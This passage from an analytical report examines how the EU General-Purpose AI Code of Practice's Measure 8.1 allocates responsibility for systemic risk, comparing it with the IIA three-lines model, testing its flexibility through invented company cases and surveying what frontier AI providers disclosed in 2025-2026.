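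Some of the Code's wording is also close to the IIA's. The IIA describes the second line's contribution as "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", and the Code uses "support and monitoring". Under the IIA's model, auditors report on the "adequacy and effectiveness" of risk management, and under the Code they report on its "adequacy". The Code's term "ownership" must come from elsewhere, since the IIA's 2020 paper refers only to managing risk. The word appears in the IIA's 2013 paper and the Basel Committee's 2015 guidance.

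The omission of "challenge" and "effectiveness" matters. A risk officer who only has to monitor can record a concern without telling the head of research that a conclusion is wrong, which a duty to challenge would require. Challenge does appear in Measure 8.3, but only in an example of what may indicate a healthy risk culture. Including "effectiveness" would have settled whether assurance also covers how the company's procedures work in practice.

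Other similarities are weaker evidence. Barrett and colleagues put a head of research, a chief risk officer and a chief audit executive in charge of the three lines, and the Code uses the same job titles as examples. But their guidance dates from June 2025, and the March draft already contained the first two titles. Both texts may well draw on Schuett's 2022 paper, which Barrett and colleagues cite. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the working group on governance, comes from GovAI, where Schuett was a research fellow. The introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also lists literature on AI governance and industry best practice as influences. These links make Schuett's influence likely but do not prove it.

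The Code as a whole draws on more than the three-lines model. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Siméon Campos, founder of SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' safety frameworks, observed that industries as different as chemicals, aviation and nuclear power have converged on the same steps for managing risk, and that the Code builds on them. The European Commission similarly relates Commitment 8 to best practices in "other safety-critical industries". These similarities don't establish that any particular arrangement was borrowed, since several industries can arrive at the same one independently. Board risk committees are not unique to the three-lines model either, and the IIA mentions committees only as something a governing body may set up.

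### Stricter on the risk officer, looser on the auditor

The ban on combining roles means that at least one top executive can question a launch without running the department that wants it. The drafters did not explain why they were stricter than the IIA on this point. One good reason would be that a bank's trading losses fall first on the bank, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on outsiders. The people who build the model therefore have less to lose if they are careless.

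According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, a revised version of the model replaced the 2020 paper on 8 July 2026, a year after the Code came out. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is the same and that second-line functions keep enough organisational separation to spot patterns and emerging risks. This separation is a little closer to the Code, but the definition of the second line is now very broad. Norman Marks, a writer on governance and risk, complains in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* that information security and finance would belong to both the first and second lines.

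The Code mostly avoids this problem because it bars an executive from being the risk officer only if he or she also runs core business activities that may produce systemic risk. A head of security, for example, usually does not run such activities and could therefore be the risk officer. The same person might then monitor security measures that his or her own team had built.

The Code sets a lower standard for internal audit than the IIA does. The IIA expects every governing body to establish an independent audit function, which its *Three Lines Model* describes as the body's "eyes and ears". The Code lists internal assurance providers only "if available", and even its standard arrangement accepts an "equivalent". It also omits the IIA's protections for the head of audit, so a company could staff its assurance team with people whose careers depend on the chief executive.

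The IIA represents auditors and has an interest in making them sound indispensable. It concedes on its website that not all organisations are required to have internal audit. The drafters may also have been realistic, since Schuett had found no public evidence that frontier developers had an internal audit function. But a new profession of AI auditors would need more protection than an established one, because its members cannot yet point to settled methods when an executive disputes their findings.

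Companies that do have internal auditors often give them second-line work too. *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy Between Internal Audit and Risk Management* reports that roughly 32 percent of internal audit leaders in an IIA survey had at least some involvement in the second line. The IIA allows this with safeguards that the Code lacks. An AI developer would be strongly tempted to do the same, because its risk officer would want an auditor who understands model evaluations to help design them. That auditor could not then credibly tell the board that the evaluations are sound.

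### Boards, tests and computing power

The Code lets a council replace the board as overseer, which can split the powers that the IIA gives to a single governing body. Suppose a council learns that the risk officer has too few staff to test a new model properly. Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies oversee the allocation of resources, so unless the council can direct them, it has to ask the board for more staff. The advantage of a council is that its members may care less than the directors do about a profitable launch.

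A less obvious change is that the Code lets "Signatories" decide how much risk to accept and does not reserve that decision for the overseers. The executives who own the risk could therefore draft the threshold at which their own model counts as too dangerous. Signatories must define and justify their criteria in the Framework, which needs whatever approvals the company's procedures require, but those procedures need not involve the board.

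There is a case for not copying the IIA here, because a bank's board can choose to risk its shareholders' money, but an AI developer's board has no comparable authority to accept a risk of mass casualties on behalf of the public. That argument applies even more strongly to letting the head of research set the threshold alone. The AI Office can at least object, since it receives the criteria and their justification.

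The IIA's second line may also test and analyse, so the risk officer's part in risk assessments is a smaller departure from the IIA than it looks. The task matters more at an AI developer, where the staff who run the tests are the first to know how dangerous a model is. Under the standard arrangement, those staff can report to an executive who isn't trying to launch the model.

The IIA's paper refers to resources only in general terms and does not mention computing power. Risk staff at an AI developer need computing power that the company could otherwise use to make money, whereas a bank's risk staff seldom need anything the traders would use that way. Measure 8.2 gives the risk officer grounds to ask for a share. The head of audit could use the same measure to ask for enough computing power to repeat a sample of the evaluations, so that the audit would not rely on documents alone.

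### Which old weaknesses remain

The Code deals best with unclear responsibility for a model. Two executives can still each assume that the other is responsible, but the board knows whom to call in.

Making the risk officer a top executive also partly answers the complaint that risk departments lack rank, because the officer can argue with the head of research as an equal. But the standard arrangement has none of the protections that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted for heads of risk, such as direct access to the board. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the second line report to the board or its risk committee, but the drafters used the job title without this reporting line.

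Arndorfer and Minto had also warned that auditors may misjudge where the risks are. The Code helps somewhat by requiring, outside Commitment 8, that every Signatory examine the same four risks, including weapons and manipulation. Auditors can ask about each one even if the researchers consider it far-fetched, but they may still look at the wrong team or the wrong version of a model.

The central conflict of interest remains, because the executives who own the risk also gain from the product. Unlike the bank auditors Zhivitskaya observed, the risk officer and auditors who check these executives will also gain from a successful launch if the AI developer pays them in shares. Measure 8.3 mentions incentives only as an example of what may indicate a healthy culture.

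Auditors' lack of technical skill is probably the most serious weakness the Code inherited from the three-lines model. Few auditors can tell whether a model performed badly on a test because it lacked the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. The Code sets out what experience model evaluation teams should have, but not what auditors need to know. Independent external evaluators only partly make up for this.

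### The case for the borrowing

One argument for borrowing the three-lines model is the conflict of interest, which is much the same at an AI developer as at a bank. Having someone else check a decision also costs little compared with training a frontier model.

The drafters also added duties that the IIA's model lacks, such as setting criteria for acceptable risk in advance and reporting to a regulator. Campos says the Code's structure makes it harder to game, because each detailed measure serves a broader commitment. A company that appoints a chief risk officer and then ignores her would still fail to fulfil the measure's purpose.

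Campos also observes that many industries have converged on the same practices. This offers limited support for the case, because industries can agree on the steps for assessing and reducing risks and still disagree about who should carry them out.

### The case that it gives false comfort

A critic can object that the drafters turned a way of describing companies into a test for them. Marks recalls that, when the 2013 version came out, IIA leaders said it was meant to explain internal audit and its relationships with others in the company, and was not a governance framework for organisations to adopt. Morrison (2026), in *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model*, reports that the Society for Corporate Governance raised a similar worry about the 2026 revision, urging the IIA to keep the model conceptual and avoid wording that people could treat as prescriptive.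 Marks also asks which decisions by a board or senior management the model changes. The Code's version changes some appointments, but nobody has shown that it changes decisions about launches.

The critic's best point is that assurance in the IIA's sense needs established criteria for the auditors to apply, and for frontier AI the provider writes many of them itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. All three lines can therefore work as designed and still fail to catch a dangerous model. If the researchers choose a test that is too easy, the risk officer's staff can run it correctly, the auditors can confirm that they did, and the committee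 can receive a favourable report.

Martino Lena's complaint is too strong when applied to Signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria in the Framework and keep a record of key decisions in their risk assessments. But the AI Office gets that record only if it requests it, and it must know enough to find the weak point.

The AI Office may also be tempted to rely on the company's own auditors. Xiao (2026) reports in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers in American banking have warned that the authorities are substituting auditors for supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. An auditor who expects the regulator to read a report may word it more cautiously, and managers have more reason to press for a mild one. The AI Office does not routinely receive audit reports under the Code, which reduces this danger but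 makes it harder for the Office to notice a poor audit.

The defender has the better argument on ownership and on the risk officer, where the Code is more specific than the IIA and corrects faults that contributed to real failures at banks. The critic has the better argument on assurance. In the earlier example of a model that is good at hacking, the auditors found that the staff had only six days to test the safeguards, which they could see from a calendar. But they would have needed to know a good deal about hacking to judge whether breaking into 20 simulated networks was the right test.

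## How far a provider may depart from the standard arrangement

A Signatory may depart from the standard arrangement and still fulfil Measure 8.1. The measure firmly requires it to define responsibilities, but its duty to allocate them is flexible.

### Two duties and an option

Every Signatory must "clearly define responsibilities" for managing systemic risk, and the Code does not qualify this requirement. Even a company with a very unusual structure must be able to name who holds each of the four responsibilities, so a policy that makes safety everyone's job would not be enough.

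Signatories must also allocate the responsibilities across the levels of the organisation, but only "as suitable for the Signatories' governance structure and organisational complexity". A company with two layers of management does not need the chain of delegation that a company with ten may need, and one person may hold more than one responsibility. This flexibility has a limit, because Samwald and colleagues list three levels without any condition: the supervisory function or another independent body, the executive function, and the operational teams. If a chief executive took on all four responsibilities, the company would have defined them clearly but not spread them across those levels.

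The Code of Practice presumes that a Signatory fulfils the measure "if" it adopts the standard arrangement, not "only if" it does, so a company does not break the commitment by choosing a different one. It must then show, without relying on the presumption, that its allocation of responsibility is clear and suitable.

The chapter is stricter about departures elsewhere. Under Measure 6.2, a Signatory that omits a listed security measure must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in its report on the model. Measure 8.1 has no such requirement, so on its wording, a provider's own structure does not have to work as well as the standard arrangement. A provider that can show equal results will still find it easier to convince the AI Office, because one of the chapter's recitals favours alternative methods that are more efficient and at least as safe.

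### What the presumption does and does not do

Suppose a Signatory has made all four assignments. If the AI Office asks about Measure 8.1, the company can produce the board resolution that set up its risk committee and the job descriptions of the executives concerned. It does not have to explain why this structure suits it. The AI Office has to give reasons if it thinks the structure is inadequate.

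The presumption applies only if a provider makes all four assignments. A company with a risk committee, risk owners and a separate risk officer, but nobody to provide assurance, loses the presumption for the whole measure. The three assignments it made are still good evidence that it has fulfilled most of its duty.

The presumption also concerns only whether the company has assigned the responsibilities, not whether anyone carries them out. A company whose risk committee never meets may still satisfy the literal conditions. But it would have trouble meeting the Code's other requirements, because Signatories must implement the Framework they have written and regularly assess whether they are following it.

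The Code does not specify whether the AI Office can rebut the presumption, but the Office probably can. The presumption applies only where the company adopts the four assignments "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", so the Office could argue that a company's version of the arrangement is too weak for its model. A risk committee that meets once a year might be enough for a company whose models are less capable than the leading ones, but not for one about to release a model that can break into company networks.

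The presumption in Measure 8.1 is much weaker than the one harmonised standards create. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the Act's obligations, so far as the standard covers them. The presumption in Measure 8.1 comes from the Code and covers only one of its measures, so a Signatory that relies on it must still adhere to the rest of the chapter.

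Commentators disagree about whether the Code as a whole gives a presumption of conformity. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), providers who sign the Code and abide by it benefit from one. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge takes the opposite view in *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the Act supports the blog. Under the Act's recital on codes of practice, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, harmonised standards "should grant providers the presumption of conformity", while codes only help providers to demonstrate compliance. A provider that mistakenly believed the regulator had to disprove its compliance might not keep good records.

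### The flexible phrases

The glossary's definition of "as appropriate" includes "necessary" as well as "suitable", so a company may not leave something out merely because it is inconvenient. The phrase appears in the condition for the presumption and in the rule on external assurance. In the condition, it more likely governs how thoroughly a Signatory carries out each assignment, because the same sentence requires adherence to "all of the following". It could also mean that a Signatory may skip an assignment it considers unnecessary and keep the presumption.

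Under this definition, the standard also rises over time. A process can be appropriate because it is best practice, which the glossary defines as what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk. If most providers set up strong audit teams, a company with a weak one will find it harder to call its assurance appropriate.

**"If available"** applies to internal and external assurance providers in the list of organisational levels. Somebody must provide internal assurance even if the company has no audit department, because the definition of assurance requires "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance", which makes only the external part conditional. Reading "if available" literally would contradict this definition, since a company could then avoid assigning the responsibility by never hiring auditors.

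The phrase "if available" makes more sense for outside auditors, since few people can audit a frontier developer. Under the chapter's rules on model evaluation, a Signatory may go without independent external evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to find qualified ones. Measure 8.1 does not require a similar search for auditors, but a company that had made one could show that it was not just using "if available" as an excuse.

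The words "or equivalent" allow something other than an internal audit function to support the person who provides assurance. To be equivalent, it should do what makes internal audit useful: examine work it did not do itself, have access to the records and people it needs, and report to the overseers without executives editing its findings. A compliance team could qualify if it reported to the board's risk committee, but a quality-control group inside the research department could not.

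In the standard arrangement, the supervisory function oversees the risk processes and receives assurance about them. "Another suitable independent body", such as a council, can replace it in either role. The wording does not require the same body to fill both roles. A company could have a council oversee its risk processes while its auditors report to the board. The council would then not automatically learn what the auditors had found, so a company that divides the work this way should send the audit reports to both the council and the board.

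### The ban on running research or products

The one firm prohibition bars the monitoring executive from also running research or products, and none of the flexible phrases directly weakens it. But it is part of the standard arrangement, not the general duty to allocate responsibilities, so a Signatory that breaks it loses the presumption without necessarily breaching Measure 8.1. The Signatory then has to explain why it is suitable for one executive to build the models and also monitor the risks they create. A company with thousands of employees would struggle to do so, because it could easily appoint someone else.

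### Simpler rules for small firms

SMEs and SMCs can obtain the presumption with a simpler arrangement. The size limits come from two Commission recommendations, issued in 2003 for SMEs and in 2025 for SMCs:

| | SME | SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Fewer than 250 | Fewer than 750 |
| Annual turnover | At most €50 million | At most €150 million |
| Balance sheet total | At most €43 million | At most €129 million |

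To count as an SME, a company must meet the limit on employees and at least one of the two financial limits. AI start-ups often raise a lot of money before they earn any, and they can still qualify. For example, a developer with 150 employees, €400 million in the bank and a turnover of €30 million is an SME. A subsidiary must add its parent's figures to its own, so a technology group cannot get the simpler rules by developing its models in a small subsidiary.

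The arrangement changes as follows:

| Responsibility | Standard arrangement | Version for SMEs and SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory function, or another independent body | One member of the supervisory function may have primary responsibility |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, with operational managers below them | No change |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research or products | At least one individual in the executive function |
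| Assurance | An audit head or other relevant party, with an audit function or equivalent | The supervisory function periodically assesses the risk processes itself |

The Code is unclear on whether the ban on running research or products applies to small firms, because the sentence for SMEs and SMCs does not repeat it. If the ban did apply, that sentence would add almost nothing, since the general rule already calls for at least one executive. EU lawyers generally prefer a reading that gives each provision some effect, a principle called *effet utile*. The European Commission also considers this principle in its analysis of Commitment 8. On that reading, a small firm may let its head of research do the monitoring. The measure's purpose supports applying the ban, because a head of research would be monitoring his or her own work. A small firm would be wise to use another executive if it has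 one available.

Assurance is the weakest part of the simpler version. The same outside director may oversee the risk processes for most of the year and then sit on the board that assesses whether they are adequate. No one independent of the overseers tells the board whether the director missed something. The drafters presumably accepted this because a firm with 40 employees cannot sensibly support an audit department, but it is harder to accept for an SMC with 700 employees.

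### Proportionality, purpose and the written record

Two principles in the recitals help to decide doubtful cases. Each measure should be read in light of its purpose, and the effort a provider puts into assessing and mitigating risks should be proportionate to the size of those risks.

Providers will usually rely on proportionality and the AI Office on reading for purpose, but either principle can help either side. Proportionality counts against a small company with an unusually dangerous model, because the recital ties the effort to the risk, not to the number of employees. A separate recital allows simpler methods for small firms, but only "as proportionate". Reading for purpose can help a provider with an unusual structure that works. A company whose safety director can stop any training run and can be dismissed only by the board may serve the purpose better than a company with all the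 usual job titles.

A provider that departs from the standard arrangement should write down why. Under Measure 10.1, Signatories must keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they have adhered to the chapter. Because the glossary treats Commitment 8 as a form of mitigation, a decision to organise the company differently is probably a key decision. If Signatories rely on a particular best practice or more innovative method to show adherence, they must also keep their justification for choosing it.

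The company may store these records in different places and compile them only when the AI Office asks. But a justification written after the request arrives will look like an excuse. A short memo written when the company makes the choice would be more persuasive, setting out what the company does differently, which alternatives it considered, who checks the result and when the board will review the choice. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

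### Five test cases

All five companies are invented, and the first four are too large for the simpler rules. Unless stated otherwise, each has adopted the rest of the standard arrangement.

In one possible arrangement, the head of safety reports to the head of research. She is responsible for support and monitoring and runs no work that makes models more capable. She does not break the ban, because it does not cover reporting lines. The presumption also requires her to belong to the executive function. On a literal reading, it applies if she is a vice president who sits with the other top executives, but it does not apply if she is two levels down and the head of research speaks for her at executive meetings.

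Even in the better case, the company could easily lose the presumption. The AI Office could argue that the arrangement is not appropriate for the risks, because the person being monitored decides the monitor's pay. Measure 8.3 also lists "sufficient independence" of risk staff as a sign of a healthy culture. Without the presumption, the company would have to show that the monitor can take a dispute straight to the risk committee, and that someone other than the head of research sets her budget and bonus. It would be simpler to have her report to the chief executive.

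The presumption does not apply when the chief executive does the monitoring. The heads of research and product answer to him, so he is responsible for what they do, even if he never attends a research meeting. A claim that he has delegated those activities completely would be unconvincing, because he can overrule both executives and has more to gain from a successful launch than almost anyone else.

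The company would have to argue that the arrangement suits its structure. Its best evidence would be a risk team that sends its findings to the board committee and the chief executive at the same time, so that he cannot withhold them from the committee. The AI Office would reasonably ask why a company of this size did not appoint a risk officer. If the chief executive also chairs the board, the committee should consist entirely of outside directors.

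If a company has no internal audit function and hires outside auditors, whether the presumption applies depends on what the auditors do. If an audit firm visits once a year and leaves a report, the company has external assurance but no internal audit function or equivalent, so the presumption does not apply. If the company appoints a head of assurance who directs the firm's work all year and reports to the risk committee, the firm can plausibly count as the equivalent.

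*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) supports the second reading. Gomez and colleagues note that companies may outsource all or part of their internal audit, and that the Code does not specify who should carry it out or how it should be structured. An outside firm may be more independent than employees, but giving it access to unreleased models and security systems risks leaks. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed model, in which an internal head of audit can give outside specialists different levels of access.

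If the presumption fails, the company must explain who provides internal assurance and why occasional visits are enough. Occasional visits would be hard to justify at a developer that releases models often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 110 days between major releases, so three could occur between annual audits. The company also can't simply point to the tests and security certificates it already buys. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that such outside checks covered developers' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

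The company could start by having the firm audit its governance, for example whether worrying test results reach the people who decide on a release. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as cheaper than audits of the models, and the audits' conclusions stay valid for longer. The firm would also need fewer AI specialists, though it would learn less about whether the models are dangerous.

**An advisory council without powers.** A company gives oversight to a council of five distinguished scientists, who meet four times a year and can make recommendations that the executives are free to ignore. The presumption does not apply, because a council that cannot bind the executives is not a suitable replacement for the board.

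The company could argue that the council has influence in practice, for example by showing that the executives must answer each recommendation in writing and have changed their plans after past objections. It would be easier to make the full board responsible for oversight and keep the council as an adviser. Because the board is the supervisory function, the company would then satisfy the general duty without having to defend the council. It would still not qualify for the presumption, which calls for a specific committee or a suitable independent body. If the board gave the task to a committee of outside directors, the presumption would apply too.

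**The start-up with 150 employees** is the developer with €400 million in the bank and a turnover of €30 million. One outside director oversees the risk processes, and the chief operating officer supports and monitors them. The chief technology officer, who runs research, owns the risks, and research team managers own parts of them. Once a year, the board's outside directors discuss and approve an assessment of the Framework. The presumption applies because the start-up is an SME and has made all the assignments in the simpler version.

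If the start-up trains a model with dangerous capabilities well beyond those of its earlier ones, the AI Office could argue that one part-time director is not appropriate for the risk. The start-up would then have to show that the director has enough time and expertise, or add others. It could also outgrow the rules with only 150 employees if its turnover rose to €200 million, because it would then exceed both financial limits for SMEs and both for SMCs. Under the 2003 recommendation, a company loses SME status only after exceeding the limits for two accounting years in a row, so the start-up would have some time to set up a committee and an audit function.

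### The complaint that the duty is too strict

During the drafting, companies argued that the Code should not go beyond the Act. The Code is more detailed than earlier voluntary commitments. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) observes that it has more formal structures, leaves less room for interpretation, and covers the organisation as well as the model. Prović works at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

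The complaint is strongest for companies that already have a working arrangement. Suppose a technology group owns an AI laboratory, and the group's chief risk officer monitors the laboratory's models. The laboratory is the provider, and the group's risk officer is not one of its executives. The laboratory can appoint its own risk officer, who would do much of the same work, or explain to the AI Office why the existing arrangement is suitable. Either option takes effort, even though the existing arrangement may have been perfectly good.

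A company also cannot easily limit the change to Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI companies can comply with different rules in different markets by selling the same model everywhere and supplying fuller documentation only in the EU. Executives' roles are harder to vary by market. If an American developer separates its risk officer from research to satisfy the Code, the separation will in practice apply to all its customers.

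A provider does not have to adopt the standard arrangement. The law firm BCLP appears to read the provisions as fairly soft, writing in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the chapter "suggests clear allocations of responsibilities". This is a fair description of the arrangement, but it understates the duty to define responsibilities, which is firm.

Critics can answer that an option with a legal advantage soon becomes the norm. This seems to be happening to the Code itself, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the "default and straightforward" way to demonstrate compliance. A cautious lawyer will advise a client to adopt the standard arrangement for the same reason, even where another structure would work better. Despite this pressure, the burden on a large developer is modest, since it needs only a committee, one or two senior appointments and an audit team.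 Some lawyers have also found the chapter too vague. Paul, Weiss noted that the drafters had cut back the detail on risk frameworks in the final Code, leaving "a lack of clarity". An optional standard arrangement can guide companies that want guidance without binding the rest.

### The complaint that the duty is too loose

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the discretion the EU's rules leave to providers, together with the industry's part in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on AI systems that act on their own. They are writing about the whole regime, but Measure 8.1 is a good example. It lets the provider decide whether its council is suitable, whether its audit team is equivalent to internal audit and whether outside auditors are available, even though the provider has a financial reason to choose the weaker check in each case.

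Defenders can reply that the provider's decision is not final, because the AI Office receives the Framework, can ask for the reasons behind it and can disagree. A stricter rule might also do little good, since researchers have not shown that any particular division of responsibility makes AI models safer. A compulsory structure could force companies to replace arrangements that work with ones that only look right.

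That reply is convincing for ownership and oversight, where companies differ for good reasons and the AI Office can learn most of what matters from the Framework. It is less convincing for assurance, where a company can combine "if available", "or equivalent" and "as appropriate" and end up with very little independent checking. The AI Office would have to ask detailed questions to find out, such as who appoints the auditors and what they have had access to.

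Martino Lena proposes addressing a related problem with a public taxonomy that would make providers' safety decisions visible without dictating them. The AI Office could do something similar for Measure 8.1 with a one-page form. Each Signatory would state who monitors systemic risk, whom that person reports to, who sets that person's pay, who provides assurance and who can dismiss them. Companies would remain free to organise themselves, and the AI Office could quickly see which of them had used that freedom to avoid being checked.

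## August 2025 to July 2026: what providers published about their allocation

A year after the duties for systemic-risk models took effect, OpenAI had publicly named a holder for one of the four responsibilities, and Google had named none. Both companies may have told the AI Office much more than they published.

### Why the public record is thin

The AI Office sees each Signatory's full Framework, but Signatories publish a summary only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, they may also remove details from the summary to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary if all their models are "similarly safe or safer" than models the Code accepts as safe points of comparison.

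Measure 10.2 also sets no minimum content for a Framework summary, although a Model Report summary must at least outline the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. A company can therefore leave the allocation out of its Framework summary. Naming a chief risk officer seems unlikely to help an attacker or a competitor. A company could more plausibly justify the omission by arguing that the public can assess the risk without knowing who holds the post.

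Some of what providers have published is due as much to California law as to EU rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI uses one document for both sets of rules, and Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law.

That law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fines encourage companies to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. A company that promises to have a head of audit and then leaves the post vacant may be in violation, a risk it could have avoided by never mentioning the post.

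### METR's example of a full allocation

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published an example of what a fuller disclosure could look like. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer subject to both the EU Code and the Californian law. METR put the template in the public domain so that companies could copy it, and last updated it on 18 November 2025. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either set of rules and does not recommend it as good practice in its own right.

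For ownership and for support and monitoring, METR largely repeats the Code's standard arrangement. It is more specific than the Code about the other two responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** A board-level committee or another independent body meets at least quarterly. Its members have enough expertise in risk, and they take serious concerns to the rest of the board without going through the chief executive.
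- **Assurance:** The head of internal audit is independent of the executives and reports directly to the board. He or she can interview researchers, attend meetings and commission outside audits.

These details fill gaps in the Code, which does not specify how often the overseers should meet or what they should know. METR also in effect restores the sentence on the audit function's independence that the drafters dropped from the final text. METR's auditors can check both whether the company's framework is adequate and whether the company follows it, while Measure 8.1 mentions only adequacy.

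METR's proposal goes furthest beyond the Code on outside review. At least every quarter, independent experts would answer questions such as whether the company's internal models are far more capable than the public knows, or whether a few employees could gain control of very powerful systems. Employees could comment anonymously on the experts' report, which would go to the board and to government bodies. Few developers are likely to volunteer for this. Publishing the allocation would be much easier, since METR's version is under 500 words. However, that version does not assign the release decision to anyone, so a company that copied it would also leave that decision unassigned.

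METR's footnotes also contain evidence that the Code's drafters borrowed from Schuett's 2022 paper on the three lines. METR quotes Measure 8.1, under which there "may be a cascading responsibility structure" below the executives who own the risk, beside the paper's statement that there "would likely be a cascading responsibility structure". The phrase is unusual, so it is stronger evidence of borrowing than the job titles the two texts share.

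### How the 2025 frameworks scored

Real companies were much less specific than METR's imaginary one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in 2025. Seven have signed the EU Code or its safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other five were G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA. Mistral AI, another Signatory, had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework but had not done so.

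The researchers used 65 weighted criteria in four areas, including risk governance. A company scored 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50 percent if it described a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent if its description was exemplary. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher initially assessed the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

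These were the results for the criteria closest to Commitment 8:

| Criterion | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee (oversight) | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine at 10% or below |
| Named risk owners (ownership) | Microsoft, 75% | Anthropic and NVIDIA 50%; nine at 25% or below |
| Executive risk officer (support and monitoring) | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%; eight at 0% |
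| Internal audit (assurance) | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI 10%; seven at 0% |
| External audit (assurance) | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%; OpenAI 50%; Cohere 25% |
| Risk culture | NVIDIA, 75% | Anthropic and xAI 50%; eight at 10% or below |

The twelve companies described how they make decisions better than they described who checks them. Ten scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but most scored zero for a risk officer or for internal audit.

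The median score for risk governance as a whole was 20 percent, and Anthropic scored highest, at 49 percent. A company that combined the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would have scored 75 percent. This 55-point gap between the median and the combined score was the widest in any of the four areas. SaferAI's researchers suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. If so, most companies could have written better governance provisions by drawing on existing practices.

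Some of the higher scores are based on little evidence. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit because its framework is subject to company-wide procedures that include "independent internal audit". The researchers could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure. Anthropic scored highest on the risk officer because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out its framework. But this officer also approves training and deployment decisions, so it is unclear whether the role belongs to the first line or the second.

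Anthropic also committed to an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewers would report whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures worked. Measure 8.1, by contrast, calls for assurance that the processes are adequate.

The study cannot establish whether any company complies with the Code, because SaferAI took its criteria from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was. A company could score highly for committing to outside audits even if its auditors were incompetent. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came second on governance with 38 percent, so G42's ranking warrants some caution.

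A table by the Future of Life Institute (2025) follows the Code more closely because it compares companies' frameworks directly with Measures 8.1 to 8.3. The institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with board-level oversight, but most of the audits the two companies described concerned the security of their models, which is only part of systemic risk. At xAI, the institute found risk owners but no body for oversight or for support and monitoring, and no mention of audits.

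### Later ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, concluded that companies' practices fell short of emerging standards, including the EU Code. It listed independent oversight among the basic requirements that companies still failed to meet, and noted a persistent gap between what companies published about governance and what they did.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the most recent rating, again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of the six areas, including governance and accountability. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66, equivalent to a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Of the nine companies rated, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

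Whether a company signed the Code was a poor predictor of its grade. Two of the three that failed, xAI and Mistral, are Signatories, while Meta, which refused to sign, came fourth. The index also covers much more than Commitment 8. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists the other areas as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety and information sharing. A company could improve its overall grade without appointing a risk officer or an auditor, so the companies' own documents are a better source on who holds which responsibility.

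### What Signatories disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's EU Framework, has a short section on responsibility. It identifies OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and gives "systemic risk oversight" to that company's board. OpenAI does not say who is responsible for ownership, support and monitoring, or assurance. It mentions legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk functions follow the framework, but not who carries them out or who receives the results.

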